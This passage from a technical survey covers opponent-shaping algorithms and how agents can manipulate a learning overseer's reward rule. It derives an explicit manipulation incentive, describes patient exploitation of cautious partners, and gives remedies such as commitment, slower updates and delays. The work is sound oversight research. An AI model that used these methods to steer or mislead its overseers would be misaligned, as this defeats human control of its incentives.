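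The proposed remedy, the Shared Value Prior, is to build the assistants to assume that all humans want similar things. One human's honest feedback then also helps the other team's assistant, so that assistant has a reason to listen instead of interfering. In the vaccine game, the assistants assume that the two humans' values of $\theta$ differ by less than $\varepsilon$, and Ward and colleagues show that the remedy works if $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/18.

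The 1/18 threshold follows from the rewards. Making 50 of each type is worth 50 to anyone, while making 90 of the first type is worth $90\theta$, which is more only if $\theta$ is above 5/9. Similarly, making 90 of the second type is better only if $\theta$ is below 4/9. If the humans prefer different types, one $\theta$ is above 1/2 and the other is below it. If the two values also differ by less than 1/18, both lie between 4/9 and 5/9, so 50 of each is best for both teams. The assistant can discover this only if the other human answers honestly, and its threat would prevent that.

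The remedy depends on the assistant being uncertain about its own human's preferences. As it learns them, it gains less from listening to the other human and has more reason to interfere. Even at the start, it may gain more from influencing the other human than from listening. It might also interrogate that person for as much information as possible. And if the humans' values differ, assuming that they match can cause the teams to miscoordinate.

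Commenting on Ward's account, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this was a temporary solution at best. He was also wary of giving agents an assumption that might be false, especially for a temporary benefit. Ward agreed and said he wasn't sure he endorsed the Shared Value Prior. He suggested keeping agents uncertain for longer, for instance by modelling human preferences as changing over time, but said he had struggled to find a more robust solution.

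## Facing agents built to shape other learners

Opponent-shaping algorithms train an agent to influence how other agents learn. Researchers developed them mainly to get selfish agents to cooperate, but the algorithms maximise the agent's own return, so the agent will exploit a partner if that yields a higher return. An agent trained this way would treat an overseer that learns as another learner to influence.

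### The LOLA update

LOLA, the algorithm from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, starts from the assumption that the other agent is a naive learner. Agent 1 predicts that agent 2 will next change its parameters by

$$\Delta\theta_2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

where $\eta$ is agent 2's learning rate. Agent 1 then maximises the return it will have after that step. If the step is small, this return is approximately

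$$V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2)\approx V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)+(\Delta\theta_2)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1$$

Both factors in the added product depend on $\theta_1$, so the gradient has three terms:

$$\underbrace{\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1}_{\text{own gradient}}+\underbrace{(\Delta\theta_2)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1}_{\text{anticipation}}+\underbrace{\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2}_{\text{shaping}}$$

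A naive learner uses only its own gradient. The anticipation term adjusts for agent 2's expected parameter update, and the original LOLA leaves it out. The shaping term is the product of how much agent 1 gains from a change in agent 2's parameters and how much agent 1 can influence that change.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the shaping term is zero. If the agents cooperate with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, agent 2's expected payoff is $V_2=1-p_2+3p_1$. Its gradient with respect to $p_2$ is −1 whatever agent 1 does, so a LOLA agent can't shape the other agent's updates and learns to defect.

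When the game repeats, agent 1 can respond to its partner. Suppose it cooperates with probability $x$ after the partner cooperated, $y$ after the partner defected, and $c_0$ in the first round. The partner cooperates with probability $q$ in every round. At $\gamma=0.9$, the returns are

$$V_1=10-c_0-9\big(qx+(1-q)y\big)+30q$$

$$V_2=10(1-q)+3c_0+27\big(qx+(1-q)y\big)$$

The partner's gradient is $-10+27(x-y)$, so it learns to cooperate only if $x$ exceeds $y$ by more than about 0.37. If $x$, $y$ and $q$ are all 0.5 and $\eta$ is 0.01, agent 1's gradient consists of:

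| Term | Effect on $x$ | Effect on $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Own gradient | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| Anticipation | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| Shaping | +8.1 | −8.1 |

A naive learner lowers both $x$, its probability of cooperating after its partner cooperates, and $y$, its probability of cooperating after its partner defects, so it ends up defecting. A LOLA agent raises $x$ and lowers $y$, which moves it towards tit-for-tat and gives its partner a reason to cooperate.

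*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA) used a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation is worth −1 per round and mutual defection −2. Over 50 runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. When a LOLA agent was paired with a naive learner, it got −1.28 and its partner −1.54, so both did better than two naive learners.

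LOLA needs the partner's parameters, but an agent can estimate them from the partner's actions. In the Coin Game, agents should leave each other's coins alone. When LOLA agents knew each other's parameters, about 80% of the coins they collected were their own colour, compared with about 60% when they had to estimate the parameters. An overseer that keeps its parameters secret may therefore make shaping less effective without preventing it.

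### Why LOLA can leave an equilibrium

At a fixed point, every agent's own gradient is zero, so naive learners stay there. The predicted step $\Delta\theta_2$ is also zero, which removes the anticipation term. The shaping term can still be nonzero, because it depends on how agent 2 would respond if agent 1 moved. In *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018), Letcher, Foerster and colleagues showed that this term can push LOLA agents away from a fixed point and leave both worse off.

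In their example, two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite directions and choose efforts $e_1$ and $e_2$, which can be negative. Each tries to minimise a loss:

$$L_1=(e_1+e_2)^2-2e_1,\qquad L_2=(e_1+e_2)^2-2e_2$$

Each rider prefers to pedal forwards, but both lose if their efforts don't roughly cancel. Every pair of efforts that adds up to 1 is a fixed point, and the two losses then add up to zero. With a learning rate of $\alpha$, rider 1 predicts that pushing one unit harder will make rider 2 push $2\alpha$ less at the next step, which would lower rider 1's loss by $4\alpha$. Rider 2 makes the same prediction about rider 1, so both push harder. If they settle, it is where

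$$e_1+e_2=\frac{1-2\alpha}{1-4\alpha}$$

At $\alpha=0.1$ this sum is 4/3, and the average loss is 4/9 instead of 0. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour arrogant, because each agent expects the other to give way.

The same property lets LOLA agents escape bad equilibria. If both agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma above always defect, $x$, $y$ and $q$ are all zero. Agent 1's own gradient for $x$ is also zero, but its shaping term is still 8.1, so agent 1 begins to reward cooperation that its partner hasn't yet tried.

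Leaving out the shaping term gives an older method called LookAhead, which preserves fixed points but mostly defects in the prisoner's dilemma. Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) adds back a fraction $p$ of the term. If $g$ is the LookAhead update for all agents together and $h$ is the shaping term, the agents follow $g+p\,h$. Two rules limit $p$, and SOS uses the smaller of the two limits:

- **Direction.** If $h$ points against $g$, so that $g\cdot h<0$, then $p$ is at most $a\lVert g\rVert^2/\lvert g\cdot h\rvert$, with $a$ between 0 and 1. The combined update then always has a component in LookAhead's direction.
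- **Distance.** When the length of the agents' own gradients falls below a threshold $b$, $p$ is at most the square of that length. Shaping therefore fades out as the agents approach a fixed point.

Letcher and colleagues proved that agents using SOS converge to a stable fixed point if they start close enough to it and learn slowly enough. In 300 runs of the tandem game, the agents' average loss went to 0. They matched LOLA agents at cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, where the researchers set the distance threshold $b$ to only 0.1 to avoid settling at poor fixed points. The distance rule applies equally to good and bad equilibria, so a larger threshold risks preserving mutual defection.

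### When both agents shape each other

When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes the other is a naive learner. A second-order LOLA agent instead assumes that its partner uses LOLA. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, this brought no advantage. A second-order agent scored −1.17 against a LOLA agent, while two LOLA agents scored −1.04 each. The partner could also move up an order, and the two agents could keep doing this indefinitely.

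Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, showed that going up the levels doesn't always lead to a stable answer. In the tandem game with a learning rate of 1, the predicted step roughly doubles at each level. COLA, short for Consistent LOLA, looks directly for two update rules $f_1$ and $f_2$ that are correct about each other:

$$f_1=\alpha\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+f_2),\qquad f_2=\alpha\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1+f_1,\theta_2)$$

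It trains two neural networks to make the left and right sides of these equations equal. In the tandem game at a learning rate of 1, the remaining error was close to zero, compared with about 131,000 for sixth-order LOLA.

Researchers had suspected that arrogance came from the agents' false assumptions about each other. Willi and colleagues disproved this by showing that even consistent update rules, under which the agents predict each other correctly, can fail to preserve the stable fixed points of the tandem game.

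Consistency did have other benefits. COLA converged at higher learning rates than LOLA, and it was the only method that always found the fair split in a bargaining game when the agents expected each other to take large steps. When they expected small steps, every method tested, including COLA, led to defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

Mutual shaping is most dangerous when it works through threats. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* reports that in a game of chicken where a crash gives each driver a reward of −100, LOLA agents learned to drive straight ahead to make the other swerve. This worked against most learners, but when two LOLA agents played each other, their rewards averaged about −86 each.

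### Learning as a game of its own

LOLA accounts for only one step of its partner's learning. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* introduces M-FOS, which trains an agent across many of the partner's updates by treating each episode as one step in a larger game. The state of this larger game contains both agents' policies, the agent's action is its policy for the next episode, and its reward is its return in that episode. The partner updates its policy between episodes by whatever method it uses. M-FOS can learn by trial and error how the partner responds, so it needs neither a model of the partner's learning rule nor access to the partner's rewards.

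In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as LOLA's, M-FOS trained against each partner over 100 episodes of learning. The average scores per round were:

| Partner | M-FOS agent | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA agent | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Another M-FOS agent | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The naive learner did worse than it would have by always defecting, which guarantees at least −2. The M-FOS agent first played something like tit-for-tat until its partner cooperated. It then alternated between defecting and a policy that rewarded cooperation just enough to keep its partner cooperating. The naive learner adjusted too slowly to find the best response to either policy.

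Even a partner that saw the M-FOS agent's next policy and played the best response to it lost out, so slow learning wasn't the only weakness. The M-FOS agent scored −0.71 against this partner. It had learned a version of the extortion strategies that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012, which make cooperation the partner's best response but give the extortioner most of the gain.

The result against LOLA depended on how M-FOS was trained. The score of −0.73 came from training with a genetic algorithm. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, both agents scored about −1, which is close to full cooperation. An overseer that withstands an attacker trained one way may therefore still be vulnerable to the same attacker trained another way.

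Which agent committed first also mattered. In the game of chicken, LOLA initially beat M-FOS by 0.87 to −0.94, because the M-FOS agent started with a random policy and, after a single update, the LOLA agent committed to driving straight. When M-FOS could also choose its starting policy, it won by 0.5 to −1.5.

Two M-FOS agents learned to cooperate when their training schedule first paired them with naive learners and gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) states that training against naive learners commonly produces exploitation, while training M-FOS agents against each other produces reciprocity. A designer therefore can't predict a shaper's behaviour from its algorithm alone.

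Past play can reveal enough about the partner's parameters that the state of the game over learning doesn't have to include them. Shaper, the method in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), is a simplified version of M-FOS that combines M-FOS's two policies, one for playing and one for influencing the partner, in a single recurrent network, a neural network with a memory. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) explains that this memory lasts from one episode to the next. The agent can therefore react to moves in the current episode and also track how its partner has been learning.

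### Advantage Alignment

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) presents a simpler way to shape other learners that doesn't require simulating their updates. It uses advantages, where agent $i$'s advantage $A^i_t$ is how much better the actions in round $t$ are for it than what it expects on average in that state.

The method assumes that agent 2 chooses an action $b$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q_2(s,b)}$, where $Q_2$ is the action's long-run value to agent 2. Agent 1 can therefore make an action more likely by making it more valuable to agent 2, which it does by treating agent 2 well afterwards. It should do this for actions that were good for agent 1 and treat agent 2 badly after actions that weren't. The resulting formula replaces agent 1's ordinary advantage with

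$$A^*_t=A^1_t+\beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t$$

The sum in brackets measures how well the interaction has gone for agent 1 so far. Agent 1 learns to favour actions that help agent 2 if the sum is positive, and actions that hurt agent 2 if it is negative.

For example, suppose that both agents cooperate half the time in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, regardless of what happened before. Each earns 2 on average. If both cooperated in the previous round, agent 1 earned 3 and had an advantage of +1. Averaged over agent 2's next action, cooperating again costs agent 1 0.5 relative to its average and gives agent 2 an extra 1.5. With $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the new advantage of cooperating is

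$$-0.5+0.9\cdot(0.9\cdot 1)\cdot 1.5\approx 0.7$$

After mutual defection, agent 1's past advantage is −1 and the same calculation gives about −1.7. The agent therefore learns to cooperate after cooperation and defect after defection. In experiments, Duque and colleagues' agents learned a policy close to tit-for-tat.

Duque and colleagues also state a theorem that the extra term is zero at a Nash equilibrium, so agents already playing one stay there. When the equilibrium involves no randomness, the term is zero because every action the agents take has an advantage of zero. Permanent mutual defection, which naive learners usually reach, is such an equilibrium. The method does not remove it, but agents that start elsewhere learn tit-for-tat.

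In a negotiation game, agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with one another and resisted exploitation by a player that always made greedy demands. Agents trained on the sum of everyone's rewards also cooperated with one another, but they kept cooperating even when an ordinary learner took advantage of them. An overseer that gives all its agents a common reward should therefore check what happens when an outsider joins.

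In a harder test, five agents shared apple bushes with two exploiters, and apples stopped growing back when the agents picked too many. The best of ten trained Advantage Alignment agents scored 1.63 on a normalised scale, while no other method scored above 0.94.

### Shaping by language models

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether language models can shape one another. Two copies of Gemma 2, a small model with two billion parameters, played repeated games by producing a single token per move. One copy, the naive learner, updated its parameters after every episode of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes, to maximise its total reward over all of them. The shaper's prompt contained the last round's moves and a count of every earlier outcome, which gave it information about the results of its partner's updates.

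Each result below is an average over five training runs, except where two naive learners played chicken, which had ten. After each run, the trained pair played 100 games:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper quickly reduced its cooperation, then held it steady to keep its partner cooperating, and finally reduced it further. The partner ended up with far less than the reward of 1 it could have secured by always defecting. It had almost stopped defecting, which may be why it no longer discovered that defecting would earn it a higher reward. Giving a naive learner a summary of all the moves in the current episode wasn't enough to produce these effects.

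Starting with a less cooperative partner delayed exploitation but didn't prevent it. Garcia Segura and colleagues chose action labels that made the partner initially cooperate about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The shaper's final scores were 3.99, 3.95 and 3.98, and the partner's were 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07. The shaper had to reward initially less cooperative partners for longer before it could exploit them. An agent could likewise reward an initially cautious overseer for longer before exploiting it.

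Shapers also helped their partners when their own rewards favoured it. In the stag hunt, about 90% of runs without a shaper ended with both agents hunting hare, and the average reward was 1.30 each. With a shaper, both hunted stag and earned 3.96. The researchers also changed the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation was the shaper's best outcome, without changing the partner's payoffs. The partner then learned to cooperate and earned 2.86 instead of 1. An overseer could do the same by controlling one of the players instead of adding to the others' rewards. Giving the shaper the sum of both payoffs worked less well because it created an equilibrium in which the shaper cooperated and its partner defected.

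These were simple games with two actions, and the models couldn't talk to each other. Garcia Segura and colleagues leave open how the results would change with larger models or conversation. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies shaping defensively, using Advantage Alignment to train language models to cooperate while resisting exploitation.

### Shaping in a simulated economy

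*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applies Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, a simulation of companies and investors over 100 years of climate risk. Five companies decide how much to spend on reducing the risk, and three investors decide which companies to fund. Each company pays for its own risk reduction, but every company benefits from it.

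With the simulator's original settings, even strong rewards for green investment had little effect on the outcome. The researchers therefore made spending on climate protection 70 times as effective, which created a conflict between individual and collective interests. Advantage Alignment agents then produced more total wealth than agents trained with PPO, including those whose investors received extra rewards for funding green companies. The Advantage Alignment agents also spent less on climate protection but ended with the same climate risk, because they spent at the critical times and shared the cost.

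Agents trained on the sum of all rewards failed to find the best outcome once there were more than two companies and two investors. Advantage Alignment still worked with up to ten agents. The researchers suggest that summed rewards make it hard for each agent to learn which results its own actions caused.

Shaping may not be the only reason Advantage Alignment did better. All the companies trained with it shared one set of parameters, and all the investors shared another. The PPO agents learned separately, because sharing parameters made them perform worse. Duque and colleagues also identify a temporary bias towards cooperation. While policies are improving, the agents' estimates of average value lag behind, so their past advantages look positive. The formula then rewards actions that help others, much as training on summed rewards would. The bias fades as the estimates catch up, but by then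 it may have kept the agents away from bad equilibria.

### When the other learner is the overseer

The LOLA derivation also applies when the other learner is an overseer. Let $\phi$ be the parameters of its reward rule and $\widetilde W$ the objective it follows, including its look-ahead at how the agents will respond. Its next revision is

$$\Delta\phi=\eta\,\nabla_\phi\widetilde W(\theta,\phi)$$

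where $\eta$ is now the overseer's learning rate. Agent $i$'s return is $V_i+V_i^f$, its base return plus its expected shaping rewards. Without the anticipation term, a LOLA agent follows

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\big(V_i+V_i^f\big)+\eta\,\big(\nabla_\phi V_i^f\big)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_i}\nabla_\phi\widetilde W$$

The term multiplied by $\eta$ is the incentive to manipulate the overseer. It combines how much the agent gains from a change in the rule with how much the agent's behaviour affects the overseer's next revision. The base return $V_i$ doesn't appear in this term because it doesn't depend on the rule when the policies are fixed. The incentive disappears if the overseer stops learning or if its revisions don't depend on the agent's behaviour.

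For the overseer that learns a subsidy $c$ in the one-round prisoner's dilemma, the gradient was $2\alpha\sum_i(p_i(1-p_i))^2$, ignoring the cost of payments. An agent that cooperates with probability $p$ gains $p$ for each unit by which the subsidy rises. Its incentive to manipulate, measured as the gain per unit of $p$, is therefore

$$4\alpha\eta\,p^2(1-p)(1-2p)$$

This is positive when $p$ is below one half and negative when $p$ is above it, so it pulls the agent towards cooperating half the time, where the overseer raises the subsidy fastest.

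How much this matters depends on how far ahead the agent looks. At $c=1.1$, $p=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.01$, the agent's own gradient towards cooperation is 0.1, and the manipulation term is about $-0.0026\,\eta$. A LOLA agent would start to cooperate less only if $\eta$ were above about 39. At that $\eta$, the overseer would raise the subsidy by about 0.013 per step if both agents cooperated 90% of the time. An agent that expects each increase to last for 100 rounds would start to cooperate less at an $\eta$ of about 0.39, where the subsidy rises a hundred times more slowly. An overseer can therefore be safe from LOLA but still open to manipulation by an agent trained over the whole learning process.

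The tandem game suggests that a shaper may leave an equilibrium where naive learners would stay, because the manipulation term can be nonzero even when the agent's own gradient is zero. An overseer that looks ahead expects agents to respond to its incentives, while a shaper expects the overseer to respond to its behaviour, so each might push, expecting the other to yield. Willi and colleagues' result implies that better predictions on both sides wouldn't necessarily prevent this.

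The experiments with LOLA, SOS, COLA, M-FOS, Advantage Alignment and language models set shapers against other players of the same game, not against an overseer that learns how to change the rewards. The investment study by Duque and colleagues assumes no central planner. The closest comparison is M-FOS against LOLA, because overseers that look ahead use the same kind of gradient as LOLA. M-FOS exploited LOLA, but this is only an indirect warning for such overseers, since the LOLA agent was playing for its own reward and couldn't add rewards or penalties for its opponent.

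### Policy invariance in the game over learning

Using only potential-based shaping may not be enough for an overseer to avoid manipulation, even though it preserves every Nash equilibrium of the base game. That theorem compares the returns of fixed policies. In the game over learning, how a partner moves from one policy to the next also matters to a shaper, and potentials can change that movement.

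The effect of a fixed potential depends on how the partner learns. If the partner follows the exact gradient of its return, the potential changes nothing, because it only subtracts the constant $\Phi(s_0)$, whose gradient is zero. The shaping term in LOLA also stays the same. But for a Q-learner, adding a potential is equivalent to changing its initial Q-values, so the game played over the course of learning begins in a different state.

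An invented example shows that this can change a shaper's best strategy. Each episode is one round of the stag hunt. Two players who both hunt stag earn 4 each, a player who hunts stag alone earns nothing, and anyone who hunts hare earns 3. The shaper's partner keeps a reward estimate for each action, starting at zero, and takes the action with the higher estimate. It tries hare first. After each episode, it moves the estimate for the action it took 90% of the way to the reward it received. The overseer gives the start of the episode a potential of 5 and the end the potential of 0 that the theorem requires, so it subtracts 5 from the partner's reward whatever the players do.

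| | Without the potential | With the potential |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's estimate for hare after one episode | 2.7 | −1.8 |
| Partner's estimate for stag | 0 | 0 |
| Partner's next action | Hare | Stag |
| Shaper's best strategy | Always hunt hare | Hunt hare once, then stag |
| Shaper's later reward per episode | 3 | 4 |

Without the potential, the partner never tries stag, and the shaper can't change this. With it, the partner tries stag in the second episode. If the shaper also hunts stag, the partner's reward is 4 − 5 = −1, so its estimate for stag stays above its estimate for hare and it keeps hunting stag. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria of each episode with or without the potential, but the potential changes the shaper's best strategy over the whole learning process.

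The change helps both agents in this example, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. A different potential could make a partner easier to exploit, for instance by encouraging it to keep trying cooperation after the shaper has defected.

Potentials that respond to past behaviour also create the ratchet effect, because a shaper can profit by keeping its next starting potential low. An overseer can remove this incentive by fixing the potentials before training, but fixed potentials can still affect how the shaper's partners learn.

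## Choosing rules that keep the intervention stable

An overseer can make manipulation less attractive by keeping its rule fixed, responding slowly, changing how it learns or offering larger rewards. Each remedy depends on assumptions about the agents and has drawbacks.

### Committing to a fixed rule

If the overseer announces a payment for each action and never changes it, agents can't influence later payments. They can still game a fixed rule whose payments depend on past actions, such as the bonus described earlier for cooperating after a defection.

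An overseer that commits to a fixed rule is the leader, and the agent that adapts to it is the follower. The leader's payoff is the most the overseer can earn by committing to a strategy when the follower plays its best response. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that a leader who knows the game can get arbitrarily close to this payoff against any no-regret learner that has no weakly dominated actions. The leader adjusts its best commitment slightly so that the response it wants is strictly better for the follower than any other. A no-regret follower then chooses that response in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

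In the subsidised prisoner's dilemma, the adjustment is the margin $m$ by which the subsidy exceeds 1. An overseer that values the agents' base rewards minus its payments would get 4 per round if both agents cooperated for a subsidy of exactly 1. The margin costs it $2m$ per round. If each agent's average regret is at most $\rho$, each defects in at most a share $\rho/m$ of the rounds, and each defection costs the overseer less than 1. Its shortfall is therefore below

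$$2m+\frac{2\rho}{m}$$

which is smallest at $m=\sqrt{\rho}$, where it equals $4\sqrt{\rho}$. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024) derives the same square-root dependence on regret for games with a leader and a learning follower.

The guarantee improves slowly with more rounds. As Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, the standard exponential weights method has an average regret of at most $2h\sqrt{\ln k/n}$ after $n$ rounds, with $k$ actions and payoffs between 0 and $h$. For the prisoner's dilemma, this gives $\rho\approx0.007$ after a million rounds, so the overseer could still fall short by up to 0.33 per round.

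An overseer that doesn't adapt can't correct a mistake. If it knows only that greed and fear are equal and between 1 and 3, a subsidy of 3.1 always works. But if the true value is 1, the overseer pays the pair 4 more per round than it would with a subsidy of 1.1, or 40,000 more over 10,000 rounds. If it chooses 1.1 and the true value is 2, it never gets the pair to cooperate.

An overseer can instead commit to a learning algorithm, which fixes how its payments will respond to what agents do. This lets the overseer correct mistakes but also gives agents a reason to mislead it. Even a no-regret agent can do so. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* describes a learner that sets itself a regret budget and uses it to resist the leader's attempts to explore. With a budget of $\sqrt{T}$ over a million rounds, an agent could give 10,000 false responses that each add 0.1 to its regret.

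### Updating more slowly than the agents

An overseer that revises its rule can still lead if it does so slowly enough. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, studied a decision-maker that trains a predictive model on agents who change their data to get better predictions. They proved that the outcome approaches the one in which the decision-maker leads if it updates much more slowly than the agents, and the one in which the agents lead if it updates much faster. The slower side's choice works as a commitment because the faster side has time to settle on its best response before that choice changes.

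The slower decision-maker's total excess loss over $T$ revisions of its model grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$. This requires that its loss, after the agents have responded, is a convex function of its model. The agents also need time to settle between revisions, but a constant number of agent updates is enough if they follow the gradient of a sufficiently well-behaved loss and continue from where they left off. If something reset their behaviour at each revision, the excess loss could grow in proportion to $T$.

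Both sides can do better when the agents lead. In a simple case of one of the paper's regression problems, a person's outcome equals a feature with mean 0 and variance 1, and people can add up to 2 to the feature. The model predicts the outcome as a weight times the altered feature, without a constant term that could subtract the exaggeration. If the decision-maker leads, people add the full 2 whatever positive weight it chooses. If people lead, they know that adding $m$ will cause the model to use a weight of $1/(1+m^2)$. Their predictions then rise by $m/(1+m^2)$, which is largest at $m=1$:

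| | Decision-maker leads | People lead |
|---|---|---|
| Amount people add | 2 | 1 |
| Model's weight | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Rise in people's predictions | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Model's loss (half the mean squared error) | 0.4 | 0.25 |

In simulations with a classifier, Zrnic and colleagues also found that both sides did better when the agents led, but the difference disappeared when the agents could change their data only a little.

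This restraint requires people to act as a group. In a large population, one person's exaggeration barely changes the weight, so each would gain by adding the full 2. Groups that coordinate may also use the lead to exploit the decision-maker. As an example, Zrnic and colleagues cite a study by Marieke Möhlmann and Lior Zalmanson, who observed ride-hailing drivers logging off together to trigger higher fares and then logging back on.

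An overseer that pays for cooperation gains less by following the agents. Once their policies are fixed, payments cost it money without changing what they do, so its best response is to pay nothing. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, agents who lead would expect this and defect. The overseer therefore has to lead, which means updating slowly.

The agents may also choose how fast they update. Zrnic and colleagues point out that if both sides want to lead, both may slow down, which could prevent them from interacting. A slow agent can also unintentionally reverse the roles of leader and follower, as happened when Babes and colleagues' leader was paired with a slow Q-learner.

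### Delaying the response

Agents that look beyond the overseer's next revision can still gain from manipulating it, even if it adapts more slowly than they do. Suppose a manipulation loses an agent 1 unit of reward now and gains it 5 units when the overseer next revises its rule, $k$ rounds later. With a discount factor of $\delta$ per round, the agent benefits only if $5\delta^k>1$. At $\delta=0.9$, the later gain is worth 1.03 now if the revision is 15 rounds away and 0.93 if it is 16, so a wait of at least 16 rounds deters the agent.

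Resetting the rule every 16 rounds is not enough, because the agent can wait until the last round before a reset to manipulate, when the benefit is worth 4.5. To keep every manipulation at least 16 rounds away from its reward, each reset has to exclude the most recent 15 rounds.

The benefit of 5 could come from a payment that is 0.5 higher in every round from the reset onwards. A more patient agent values this increase more and also discounts it less while waiting:

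| δ | Value of the increase at the reset | Delay needed, in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 16 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 390 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 6,212 |

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, turned this reasoning into a general method. The agent's horizon is $H=1/(1-\delta)$, the total discounted weight of all rounds. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, everything an agent can earn from $D$ rounds onwards is worth at most $\delta^D H$ today. A delay of

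$$D=\lceil H\ln(H/\varepsilon)\rceil$$

makes this at most $\varepsilon$, so the agent never gives up more than $\varepsilon$ in the current round to influence the overseer. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the delay is 47 rounds for $\delta=0.9$ and 691 for $\delta=0.99$.

The overseer still has to learn from responses that may be slightly false. Haghtalab and colleagues show how a seller can do this when a buyer has a fixed but unknown value for a good. The seller keeps a range that contains the value and tests the price in the middle. Each answer removes a quarter of the range, rather than the half that an exact search would remove, which leaves a margin for false answers when the value is near the tested price. The seller then charges a price below the whole range for $D$ rounds before it acts on the answer. The buyer accepts this price, so the seller keeps earning money while it waits.

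An overseer looking for the lowest sufficient subsidy could search the same way and pay the top of its range while waiting. Narrowing the range from 4 to 0.1 would take 13 tests instead of 6.

The delay lowers the seller's revenue by an amount of order $\log T+H\log H$ over $T$ rounds. In other games the loss can be larger. The simplest way to add a delay is to run $D$ separate copies of a learning algorithm in turn, but this can multiply the total loss by $D$. If an algorithm already processes its data in batches, two copies can take alternate batches, which at most doubles the loss.

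If the overseer doesn't know how patient the agents are, it can run several searches at once with delays of 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each search narrows the possible values to a range. Agents may give false answers to searches with short delays, so if the ranges don't overlap, the overseer drops the results with the shortest delays until the remaining ranges do. Haghtalab and colleagues proved that this works in pricing and in security games, where a defender divides its resources among possible targets.

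The overseer also has to resist acting on what it has already seen. A third party can help by receiving the agents' actions and withholding them from the overseer until the delay has passed. *Learning to Lead* (2025) builds the delay into its algorithm. After an initial estimation stage, the algorithm keeps each new mechanism in place for a block of rounds. With 10,000 planned updates, the first stage takes a million rounds and each block lasts 101.

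A larger initial subsidy can shorten the delay. In the first section, an overseer raised an agent's subsidy from 1.1 to 2 after a defection. The agent lost only 0.1 by defecting, so the overseer would need a delay of 43 rounds to deter an agent with $\delta=0.9$. If the subsidy started at 1.5, the agent would lose 0.5 by defecting and gain less from the increase, so a delay of 22 rounds would be enough.

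### When the agents are patient

No delay is long enough for an agent that doesn't discount at all. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, proved that this limit applies to every pricing algorithm, not only to those that use delays. A seller offers a good to the same buyer in each of $T$ rounds. The buyer's value is between 0 and 1, and the buyer knows the seller's algorithm. The researchers compare the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would earn if the buyer accepted every price below its value. For any algorithm, there is a buyer against whom the seller loses at least

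$$\frac{H}{12}$$

where $H$ is again the buyer's horizon, now summed over $T$ rounds. At $\delta=0.9$, this is less than 1 over the whole game. Without discounting, $H=T$, so the loss is at least about 83,000 over a million rounds.

The proof treats the whole repeated game as a single sale. A buyer with one value can imitate a buyer with any other value, so choosing how to behave over $T$ rounds is like submitting one bid. The seller's algorithm determines how often each bid wins and at what price. In a single sale, no rule earns the seller nearly the full value from every type of buyer, and repeating the sale doesn't help if the buyer cares equally about all rounds.

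A seller can learn a patient buyer's values by setting prices at random, because the buyer then has no reason to lie. But the seller can't use what it learns to charge that buyer more, because a buyer who expects this will change its answers.

The seller's records can hide the problem. If the buyer rejects every price above a very low one, a no-regret seller learns to offer the low price. Its measured regret is close to zero because the buyer would have rejected any higher price. An overseer that measures its success this way could conclude that it is doing as well as possible while an agent holds out for more.

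When buyers do discount future gains, the seller can learn, but may lose a lot of revenue in the process. One of Amin and colleagues' algorithms starts at a price of 1 and lowers it slightly after each rejection. With $H=10$ and a buyer who values the good at 1, its guarantee allows a loss of 4,001 over 10,000 rounds. In another algorithm, the seller tests each price many times before choosing one. This improves its estimates and discourages lying, because a buyer has to forgo many good purchases to distort the result.

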